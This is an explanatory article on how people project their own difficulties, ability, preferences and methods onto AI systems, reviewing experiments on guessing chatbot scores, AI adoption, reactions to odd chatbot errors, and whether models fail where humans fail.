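# How people's own competence shapes their beliefs about what AI systems are doing

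## What is a mental model of AI, and why would people build it from themselves?

A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works that a person uses to predict what it will do. People have mental models of thermostats, banks and each other, and anyone who uses a chatbot soon forms a model of it, although few users can see inside. Psychologists and computer scientists study where these models come from. People may build them partly from themselves, using what they find hard, how good they are at the task, what they would want, and how they would do it.

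Suppose an accountant and a translator run a small business together, and the books are out by 270. They give the ledger to a chatbot, which replies within seconds that someone typed 1,630 as 1,360. The translator, who had stared at those columns all morning, concludes that the system is brilliant with money and next asks it whether the business should change its pension scheme. The accountant is less impressed. Trainees learn early that a gap divisible by nine often means two digits were swapped, and he assumes the chatbot used the same trick. He would give it a trainee's work and check the results. Both saw the same answer, but each based their other beliefs about the system on their own experience of doing accounts or failing to do them.

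The accountant's idea about the trick is a process belief, which is a belief about how a system arrives at its output rather than how good the output is. He could be wrong about the trick and still be right about how far to trust the chatbot. A folk theory is a mental model that many non-specialists share and have picked up from everyday experience, talk and the media. "Computers are logical and have no feelings" is a folk theory, and neither partner needed accounting experience to acquire it.

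"Competence" also has three meanings here. Task skill is how well a person performs a task, self-assessed skill is how well they believe they perform it, and AI knowledge is how much they know about how AI systems are built and behave. Testing people's AI knowledge can give a different result from asking them how much they know. Task skill and self-assessed skill differ more than one might expect. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers guessed their own score and that of a counterpart, either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. Some of these workers had a weak counterpart, which scored about three points below the average participant. After sixteen rounds of feedback, they still guessed that they and the counterpart would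 do about equally well.

Much of the evidence depends on another distinction, between human projection, which is expecting an AI system to resemble people in general, and self-projection, which is expecting it to resemble oneself. With self-projection, people who differ from each other expect different things of the same system. If both partners had expected the chatbot to get careless towards the bottom of a long column, that would be human projection, since nearly everyone gets careless there. The accountant's certainty about the trick looks more like self-projection.

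### Why the self comes first

People often use themselves as a model for other people, expecting others to share their traits, opinions and choices. Psychologists call this social projection. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused tended to think that most others would make the same choice they had.

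Using oneself as a model for others can be reasonable. People who know only that a stranger is human have one observation to go on, their own reaction, and should give it some weight. But the inference is less reliable when the other is less like them. A chatbot has learned from human writing, so it may resemble its user in some respects, but the user can't easily tell which.

In the trivia experiment, the workers who got no feedback projected onto people much more than onto machines. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their guess for the other person much more than their guess for the AI system. Kelly and colleagues also found that these workers expected the AI system to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. This was one trivia task in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence about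 people who have since spent years using chatbots. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will treat AI the way they treat each other.

The standard account of why people would extend the habit to machines at all is that of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. Their subject is anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit nonhuman things with humanlike characteristics, motives or feelings, and they wanted to explain why it comes and goes. They named three factors:

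- how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and how well it seems to fit the thing in question;
- how much a person wants to understand and predict the thing;
- how much a person wants company.

Knowledge is the factor that matters most here. People know in detail what it is like to be a person and very little about being anything else, so they base their first guess about an unfamiliar agent on what they know about themselves and other humans. They can then correct that guess with whatever they know about the agent itself. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports Epley's blunter version, that the human lens is the only one people have. If that is right, people who know the least about AI should project the most. The theory is less useful for telling whether people project from themselves or from humans in general, because it combines both kinds of knowledge in one factor.

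People also apply social habits to machines that they know are machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass collected the evidence in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when speaking to the colleague directly. This is evidence about manners, however, and people can be polite to a machine without any underlying belief about it, so someone who thanks a chatbot may still have an accurate idea of how it works.

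Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the stronger claim that the habit gets into people's predictions even when they try to keep it out. He set this out in a 2006 draft of the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). For as long as humans have existed, every powerful intelligence a person met was another human. So people evolved to predict minds by putting themselves in the other's place, which works when the two minds are alike. *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the site Read the Sequences, explains why people still do this even though they know others differ from them. A brain is far too complicated to model in any other way, so a person allows for the other's mood, beliefs and personality by adjusting a copy of his own mind, and whatever he does not think to adjust stays human.

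*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the idea to a case from biology. Before the late 1960s, some biologists believed that predators would restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael Wade later created the conditions for this in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting groups of insects for low numbers. The adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of restraining their breeding. Yudkowsky argues that people looking for solutions mostly think of ones they would like. They think at once of limiting each couple to one child, and never consider eating their neighbours' daughters, even to reject it. He adds that pointing out the error rarely helps, because people then find neutral-sounding reasons why evolution, or an AI, would have to do what they would have done themselves.

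A commenter on the essay objected that human societies short of resources had often enslaved their neighbours instead of limiting their own births, and that Yudkowsky had mistaken his own decency for human nature. Yudkowsky replied that anthropomorphism "can just as easily be 1st-World-o-morphism and usually is". This is a substantial concession, because if the search for solutions depends on one person's preferences, then people with different preferences should predict different things, and the argument is now about people projecting themselves rather than human nature in general.

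The main experiment that Yudkowsky cites on AI is by Barrett and Keil, from 1996. They told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. Every human has these limits, so the result supports the idea that people project human traits onto AI, but it doesn't test whether they project their own individual traits.

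### The rival idea: a theory of machine

People may instead hold separate beliefs about how machines reach decisions and how this differs from the way people do. Researchers call these lay beliefs a theory of machine, by analogy with theory of mind, the psychologists' term for how people work out what others think and feel. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, lists the phrase as a keyword and found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

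People tend to believe that AI relies more on reason than humans do. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated decision-makers on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). They rated a typical person 4.33 and AI 8.35. In a bargaining game, people who thought they were playing an AI also played closer to the economic optimum than those who thought they were playing a human, so the belief affects behaviour too.

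*Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) came closer to testing whether people base their expectations of a machine on a stereotype of machines or on themselves. Participants read about a bus company on trial for killing a woman's dog, on evidence that was either 85% reliable or less direct than that. In one experiment with 317 people, some rated how likely they would be to convict, some rated a human judge and some rated a computer judge. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 4.36 for themselves, 4.61 for the human judge and 5.30 for the computer. The computer's average was reliably higher than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. So people expected another human to decide roughly as they would, and a computer to be more likely to convict.

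That counts against the simplest kind of projection, in which people assume the machine would do what they would do. It does not rule out the adjusted kind, because different people answered for themselves and for the computer, so we can't tell whether harsher participants also expected a harsher computer. The details of the stereotype are also a bit fragile. In two later experiments, English and colleagues found that people expected computers to be less influenced than humans by whether evidence was statistical or came from a witness, but the effect disappeared when cartoons accompanied the story.

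People may also build their idea of machines from their ideas about humans. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case with the example of Garry Kasparov. In 1989 Kasparov, then world chess champion, declared that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him for a long-term advantage, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought a computer would never play it, because it could not see that far into the consequences. He won that match and lost the next one, in 1997.

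On this reading, Kasparov pictured a chess machine as a human player without intuition and expected it to play like one. Deep Blue did lack intuition, but it found the moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Kasparov knew as much about chess as anyone alive, but knowing how a person finds a move like that didn't help him understand how Deep Blue did. The page presents this as a guess about what he had in mind, and one grandmaster proves little. Still, the guess makes the two accounts harder to separate than they first seem, because a stereotype of machines could itself be a picture of a human mind with parts missing.

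Both accounts may also be too coarse, because neither a single stereotype of machines nor a model built from oneself would explain why people see differences between AI systems. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* proposes that researchers study those differences.

### How a language model produces an answer

To judge which beliefs about an AI system's process are wrong, we need a rough idea of how it works. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the function. At each point, the function assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on example conversations,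 people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. When a user asks something, the model computes probabilities for the next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Many systems write out long stretches of working before they answer, and some can search the web or run a calculation in ordinary software. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* notes that systems like ChatGPT learn patterns from data rather than follow rules that a designer wrote. No programmer wrote the answer in advance, and the model doesn't look it up in a store of finished answers unless it uses a search tool. Even specialists only partly understand what goes on inside the billions of numbers, and if the accountant asks the chatbot how it found the swapped digits, its explanation may not match the computation that found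 them.

### Four things people can project

People can project at least four things onto an AI system: their own sense of what is difficult, their overall ability, their preferences, and their methods. A study showing that people project one of these does not show that they project the others.

Difficulty and ability are easy to confuse because they pull on the same number, the expected score. Kelly and colleagues separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Roughly, how well someone does on a set of questions depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the set. The same subtraction can describe what people believe. Someone guessing a chatbot's score has some idea of its ability and some idea of how hard the questions are for it, and may have taken either from himself. The researchers compared three versions:

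- People use their own ability and their own difficulties for the other party.
- People keep their own difficulties but add or subtract a fixed amount of ability ("like me, but better").
- People form both estimates independently of themselves.

The second version best fitted guesses about other humans, and the third best fitted guesses about AI, though by only a narrow margin over the second. These participants had been seeing the AI's real scores as they went along, so they had less need to base their guesses on themselves.

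Under human projection, people would expect AI to fail more often as human difficulty, the share of people who get a task wrong, rises. Under self-projection, people who find a task hard would also predict more AI failures on it than people who find it easy would. The translator's leap to pensions also starts from difficulty. She found the ledger very hard, so she reasoned that a system that could manage it must be very able.

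The direction of the effect shows whether people are projecting their own ability onto an AI. They are if skilled people expect a skilled AI and unskilled people expect a weak one. If skilled people instead rate the AI lower because they are harder to impress, they are judging it against their own ability but not expecting it to resemble them. Researchers also have to say whether they measured task skill or self-assessed skill, given how little the trivia players learned from their own scores.

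To test whether people attribute their own preferences to an AI, a study could ask them what they would choose and what the AI would choose, then check whether the two answers are correlated across people. But people who like an option usually also think that most people like it, and they may expect the AI to follow the majority. To tell whether people are attributing their own preference to the AI or the preference they think most people have, the study also has to ask what they think most people would choose.

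The accountant projected methods. Self-projection here would mean that people who solve a problem in different ways attribute different methods to the same system. Human projection would mean that everybody attributes the same human procedure to it, such as adding up a column from right to left. People can also attribute a familiar method that is neither their own nor human. For example, someone who thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers as a search engine would is borrowing a method from another machine.

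In all four cases, if people are projecting from themselves, differences between them should predict differences in what they believe about the same system. But that pattern can have other causes, because people who differ in skill differ in other ways too. Accountants have probably used more financial software than translators, and may know more about what software gets right. One way around this is to teach the trick with the nines to a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether that changes what they expect from the chatbot.

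## Do people expect AI to fail where humans fail?

On average, people do expect AI to fail where humans fail, though less strongly than they expect it of other people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) reports the most direct tests of this. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people judge an AI system by how hard its tasks are for humans. Someone who does this will be very impressed, as the translator was, by a chatbot that finds an error most people would miss, and will dismiss a chatbot that fails at something a child could do.

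### Guessing ChatGPT's maths marks

To measure human and AI performance separately, Dreyfuss and Raux chose 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. An average of about 41 adults attempted each problem online, and the researchers defined its human difficulty as the share who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

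ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, while the average person got 67%. But its mistakes were almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems, which accounted for 0.2% of the variation in its success. Unlike any of the human test-takers, it missed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including the level that nearly every adult could manage.

Other people then tried to guess these results. Each person attempted ten of the problems and gave the percentage chance that either ChatGPT (for 911 people) or a randomly chosen human test-taker (for 222) had got each one right. The two groups didn't know about each other, and accurate guesses earned a small bonus.

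For every extra point of human difficulty, people's estimates of the chance of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for the human and 0.32 for ChatGPT. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate hardly changed. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep, which might mean that people only half believed it would struggle where humans do. Or they might have thought it was better at maths, just as people in the trivia experiment expected the AI to outscore them. A gifted mathematician's scores also drop only a little as school problems get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the tenth of the human group who had the highest opinion of human test-takers. Their guesses fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same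 as the guesses about ChatGPT. That fits the idea that many people pictured ChatGPT as something like a gifted human, although the comparison rests on only about 22 people. Human difficulty also explained just 12% of the variation in guesses about ChatGPT, compared with 39% for guesses about humans, so people were drawing on other things too.

This is evidence of human projection, but not of self-projection. The slope relates people's guesses to the share of all test-takers who got a problem wrong. It doesn't show whether someone who got stuck on a problem expected less of ChatGPT than someone who found the same problem easy. Participants had just attempted each problem, and many may well have judged it by how their own attempt went. But any given person tends to miss the same problems that most people miss, so the average slope would look much the same whether or not they did. *Human Misperception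 of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found that people also project the average human onto AI choices.

### Why an easy mistake is so damaging

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these guesses with what they call the ability model. Like the analysis of the trivia experiment, it draws on item response theory, so the chance of success rises with the solver's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. The model also assumes that success is better evidence of high ability when the problem is hard, and that failure is better evidence of low ability when the problem is easy.

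An example shows where that last assumption comes from. Suppose the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty, 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which is 50% when the two are equal. A solver is either strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0), and we initially think both are equally likely. An easy problem has difficulty −1 and a hard one 2. A strong solver then solves 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak solver solves 73% and 12%.

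Suppose a solver fails an easy problem. About 5 out of 100 strong solvers would fail it, compared with about 27 out of 100 weak solvers, so most of those who fail are weak. Our belief that this solver is strong should drop from 50% to 15%. It should drop less after a failure on a hard problem, because half of the strong solvers fail those too. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| What we see | How often a strong solver does this | How often a weak solver does this | Belief that the solver is strong | Expected success on the next hard problem |
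|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 31% |
| Easy failure | 5% | 27% | 15% | 18% |
| Hard failure | 50% | 88% | 36% | 26% |
| Easy success | 95% | 73% | 57% | 33% |
| Hard success | 50% | 12% | 81% | 43% |

This reasoning works well for people. Someone who is good at calculus can nearly always add, so a single number summarizes a person's ability in a subject like mathematics fairly well.

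The reasoning goes wrong when the AI's order of difficulty differs from ours. Suppose the two difficulties are swapped for an AI, so that the problem humans find easy has difficulty 2 and the problem humans find hard has difficulty −1. If the AI fails the problem humans find easy, our belief that it is strong should fall only to 36%, because that problem was hard for it. Someone who uses the human difficulties will let that belief fall to 15% and will give the AI an 18% chance of solving the next problem that humans find hard, when the correct figure is 81%. Their only mistake is the assumption about which problem was easy for the AI.

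*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that mistakes of this kind should be common. People can notice that they are doing badly and compensate, like a student who works harder after a poor mark. AI systems lack many of the processes behind human performance, so our intuitions about how they will do from one task to the next are badly off, according to the paper.

Projection can also be partial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's version, the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI is λ times the human difficulty plus (1 − λ) times the true AI difficulty, where λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1 the person relies on human difficulty alone, and at λ = 0 the person knows what is hard for the AI. This formula can arise if people start from what is hard for humans and have a vague sense of what is hard for the AI. The vaguer that sense is, the more they should rely on human difficulty.

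To test how people learn from a single result, the researchers showed participants one problem with ChatGPT's answer, marked right or wrong. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a different, hard problem. On average, their estimates moved in the direction that the ability model predicts. Going by the estimated slopes, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also have compared the problems directly. An easy problem has little in common with the hard one they had to predict, so a failure on it might have seemed less relevant.

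### All or nothing

The ability model implies, oddly, that the best way to divide work between people and an AI can be to give the AI the hard problems and people the easy ones. This happens if, for example, people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both.

A manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on using it only for hard problems. If she tries it only on those, she sees it solve 66% where people solve 23%, and concludes that its ability is far above theirs. Under the logistic formula, an ability that high implies it would solve about 96% of the easy problems, so she gives it those too. If she tries it only on easy problems, she sees it solve 66% where people solve 78%, and concludes that it is worse than a person. She then expects it to solve about 14% of the hard problems, so she stops using it.

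Watching the AI do both easy and hard problems doesn't change her decision. No single ability number gives a 66% success rate on both. The best-fitting number implies roughly 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both rates are higher than the human ones, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version. Under full projection, giving the AI only one kind of task is never stable. Full adoption is stable if the AI performs well enough on the two kinds of task combined. Using no AI is always stable, because someone who never tries it never learns that she was wrong. They also show that as AI improves, projection first delays adoption and then leads people who adopt AI to use it even for tasks that humans still do better.

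To see whether people behave like this, the researchers ran an experiment with those success rates. Participants made 60 decisions, 30 about easy problems with a blue border and 30 about hard problems with a green border. Each time, they gave the problem to either a human or the AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each colour.

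The researchers also varied how human-like the AI seemed, assuming that people project more onto a more human-like system. For 59 people, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and instructions in the active voice. For another 58, it was a "black box", with passive instructions and no human references. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% found the best arrangement, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

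So even with Morgan, most people reached the arrangement that a full projector could never settle on. Either they projected only partly or 60 rounds of feedback were enough to correct them. I also put more weight on the fall in full adoption than on the rise in good decisions, because in an earlier run with 309 people, the black box reduced full adoption too, but people didn't choose the best arrangement any more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second run. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but a gap of about 20 percentage points in full adoption remained after adjusting for those expectations.

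### Mistakes no person would make

People also apply human standards other than difficulty to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting site ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that the site's staff have checked, so when it goes wrong it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Some of these mistakes are easier to understand than others, even when they are equally unhelpful. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a distracted person might answer about whether to put the seat in the front or the back, but it is hard to imagine a person answering about the best brand of baby food.

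The researchers picked five pairs of wrong answers like these from real conversations. Parents outside the main experiment had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but said a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each read three helpful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. About half saw the understandable mistakes and the rest saw the strange ones.

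After strange mistakes, people's estimates of how often Dewey was right fell 80% further than after understandable mistakes, and their trust fell 75% further. When they could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used it. Because those numbers are so small, the choice of link is the more reliable result.

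It is less clear whether these parents were making a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey measures the similarity of texts in its own way and that users find most of its answers very useful, so a bizarre answer from it is a weaker sign of incompetence than the same answer from a librarian. But the parents had seen five answers and knew nothing about how it matched texts. The researchers decline to call projection a bias. For someone with so little information, it is sensible to start from how a human would do. A person who assumed nothing and learned about each task separately would avoid the error but might take much longer to find out what the system is good for.

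### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer on one topic to judge how it will do on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and medicine to tracking who is playing where in a football match.

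For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little bearing on arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people think of ability in maths and physics as linked, and of ability in maths and literature as more separate. The changes people did make were regular enough for BERT, a small language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgments, to predict fairly well which pairs would cause them. BERT predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to, which fits what the ability model predicts about failures on easy questions.

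These habits can lead people to get more wrong answers from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus will reasonably assume it can do single-variable calculus too, and will rely on it for all three subjects. If she asks about each equally often, a third of her answers will be wrong. With the first model, she would ask only about arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

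To look for this in real systems, the researchers compared the questions that eight language models of the time got right with the confidence people would have had in each model's answers, as estimated by BERT. When a wrong answer was no worse than a missed opportunity, GPT-4 performed best. They then gave errors more weight, until a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on the model, and GPT-4 performed worst, behind much smaller models. Seeing GPT-4 answer correctly had made people too confident about the questions it would get wrong. Llama-2 70B, another of the larger models, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

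The effect at the 99% level was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best of the eight models scored 0.392. The study also used BERT to simulate people who had seen a single earlier answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. The result is therefore a reason to think that larger models could do worse where errors do serious harm, but only weak evidence that they did. The survey also can't be used to detect self-projection, because Vafa and colleagues modelled everyone's judgments together and left differences between people for later research.

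### Do AI systems now fail where people fail?

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are old systems. Judging what is hard for AI by what is hard for humans misleads people only if tasks rank differently in difficulty for AI than for humans. Since 2025, researchers have compared the two rankings on many kinds of task, and whether they match depends on the task.

Within a single kind of verbal reasoning, people and models often struggle with the same items. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models the beginning and end of very short stories and asked which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Items that more people got right also tended to be answered correctly by more models, with a correlation of 0.67. On items that at least three quarters of the models failed, people did no better than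 chance. On 2,000 competition maths problems, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.5 between human-assigned difficulty and the accuracy of 35 models. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models are better at predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments that human experts consider easier. For tasks like these, what a person would find hard is a rough but useful guide to where models will fail.

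Expecting AI to fail where humans fail may become less useful as models improve. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that 46 models made similar errors to people on everyday questions about cause and effect, but that the strongest models, which outscored people, resembled them less. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles when people agreed on the right answer. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the items that all three human judgments had got wrong, and inspecting those items turned up no single reason. But *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that larger models were more like humans in how they ranked the difficulty of different structures in complicated sentences.

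The kinds of task that people find harder can even be the ones that models find easier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People were least accurate on the maths and rule-following prompts (76%) and most accurate on the visual ones (84%), while the models scored 98% and 83% respectively. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models.

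That correlation probably exaggerates how strongly human and model difficulty are reversed in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. They also measured people on a larger set of prompts than they used for the 18 models. But *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports a similar reversal on tasks that economists devised for experiments on people. Language models scored 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but remained weak at counting zeros, which economists consider less demanding.

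The strongest models' abilities are also still uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). It would presumably get almost all of the 414 school problems right, so people who still expect it to fail on the hard ones would be underrating it. Yet the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, gave the same model only about 21% and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

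Most people would find research mathematics far harder than a freelance job, so someone who knew only GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score would probably expect too much of it as a freelancer. This is the same mistake as the manager's with the easy problems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still difficult to use if its users can't tell where it is reliable.

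Trying the system out first doesn't always help people predict where it will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts in fours that differ slightly in wording or layout but share the same logic. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. On the other three puzzles, the models gave 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. Anyone who had tested a model on one of those three would have had good reason, by human standards, to trust its answer to the fourth.

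## Do people measure AI by their own abilities and preferences?

People's guesses about an AI system's score depend little on how well they think they did, but their guesses about its choices depend much more on what they would choose. The evidence on scores comes mainly from the trivia experiment, and the evidence on choices comes from an experiment with small sums of money.

### Guessing its score

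In the trivia experiment, Kelly and colleagues compared people with AI that was no better at the quiz. They gave the quiz to 34 people and kept the five best and five worst scorers as human counterparts. Then, for each topic (art history, video games, cities and maths), they looked for language models with similar scores. On cities, for example, the strong humans got 71.3% right and the strong AI got 70.8%. So if participants who saw the scores still thought more highly of the AI, it was not because of the scores.

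Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by three points. That gap would have been close to zero if they had assumed the AI would do as well as they had. Feedback helped, mostly within the first four to six sets of questions. But after all sixteen sets, participants still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points above an equally strong person, and the weak AI about 0.2 points above an equally weak one.

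A gap doesn't rule out projection, because people could start from themselves and add something. So Kelly and colleagues compared the three versions described earlier, fitting each one to a participant's earlier guesses and using it to predict the next ones. The table converts their results into the typical probability each version gave to the participant's actual guess. There are 13 possible scores, so picking one at random would match the guess 7.7% of the time.

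| Version | Person, with feedback | AI, with feedback | Person, no feedback | AI, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as me | 6.8% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Like me, but better or worse | 13.5% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Independent of me | 11.9% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 17.0% |

"Same as me" does worse than picking at random, and especially badly for the AI without feedback, so people clearly weren't copying their own score across. The other two versions are much harder to separate for AI. "Independent of me" does slightly better with feedback and slightly worse without it. That reversal is weak evidence, because only about 67 people got no feedback and about half of them judged a person.

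These two versions are also more similar than they sound. Kelly and colleagues estimated the ability gap separately for each participant and each topic, so the gap in art history can be large for someone who thinks she is bad at it and zero for someone who thinks he is very good. For "like me, but better" to hold, people mostly need to expect the AI to find the same sets of questions hard as they do. Those who rate themselves highly don't also have to expect a better AI. The trivia results don't settle whether people expect the AI to share their difficulties. The maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux is better evidence, since people in it expected ChatGPT to struggle more with problems that humans find hard.

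A more direct test of whether people project their own ability is to compare their guesses for themselves with their guesses for the AI. Without feedback, the two were barely related, so participants who thought they had done badly put the AI far above themselves, and those who thought they had done very well put it slightly below. Kelly and colleagues connect this to an older finding that people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. But some of the pattern is simple arithmetic, because someone who always guesses nine out of twelve for the AI will put it above themselves if they guess five for their own score and below themselves if they guess eleven.

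People could still have been projecting a little, even though their guesses were flat. Suppose someone thinks of the AI as a much better version of herself, two units of ability ahead on the logistic scale used earlier. If she expects to get 73% right on one set and 27% on a harder one, she should expect the AI to get 95% and 73%. Her expected score drops by 46 points and the AI's by only 22, even though she projects her own sense of difficulty fully onto the AI. The guesses in the experiment seem to have been flatter than that, but a relationship this weak would be hard to see with some 30 people.

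The participants all believed that an AI is good at trivia. We would expect this if they held a theory of machine in which computers are good at retrieving facts, and gave that theory more weight than their own experience of the quiz.

### One ability or several

Participants also expected the AI's abilities in different topics to rise and fall together, much more than they expected this of a person's. They still distinguished between topics to some extent, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their guesses better than a model with a single ability.

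This affected participants' estimates for the weak AI, which got 62.5% of the maths questions and 52.1% of the video game questions right, but only 31.3% on cities and 29.2% on art history. In the first round, their guesses for maths and video games were too low on average. After seeing its poor results on the other two topics, they lowered their guesses for all four. By the end, their guesses still varied less across topics than its actual scores did. Guesses about a weak human varied more from the start.

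Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It fits the idea that people see an AI as a single machine of a certain quality, but know that a person can be good at maths and know nothing about paintings. The bias also makes mistakes like the manager's more likely, because she judged the AI by a single number for its ability.

The participants' mistake is somewhat understandable, though, because Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI to humans one topic at a time. The strong "AI system" was really four different models and the weak one was three, chosen so that their strengths followed a human pattern. Someone who expected a single system to perform more evenly across topics might have been right about a real one. As we saw, real systems are uneven too, but not necessarily in the way that people are.

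### A robot's knowledge of New York

Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005), in *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that people estimate a robot's knowledge by extrapolating from their own. They showed students in Hong Kong a video of a humanoid robot talking to an experimenter. Half the students heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a university in Hong Kong had built it. The others heard it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. The students then looked at photographs of 14 landmarks, tried to name each one, and estimated the chance that the robot could identify it. These were the average estimates in the first of two experiments:

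| Landmarks | Robot from New York | Robot from Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar in both cities | 92% | 89% |
| Familiar only in Hong Kong | 64% | 83% |
| Familiar only in New York | 58% | 57% |
| Unfamiliar in both | 34% | 48% |

The students were clearly thinking of people when they judged what the robots knew. When Lee and colleagues compared these averages with other students' estimates of a real person's knowledge, the correlations across landmarks were 0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one. Students generally gave the robots lower estimates for landmarks that few people would recognise.

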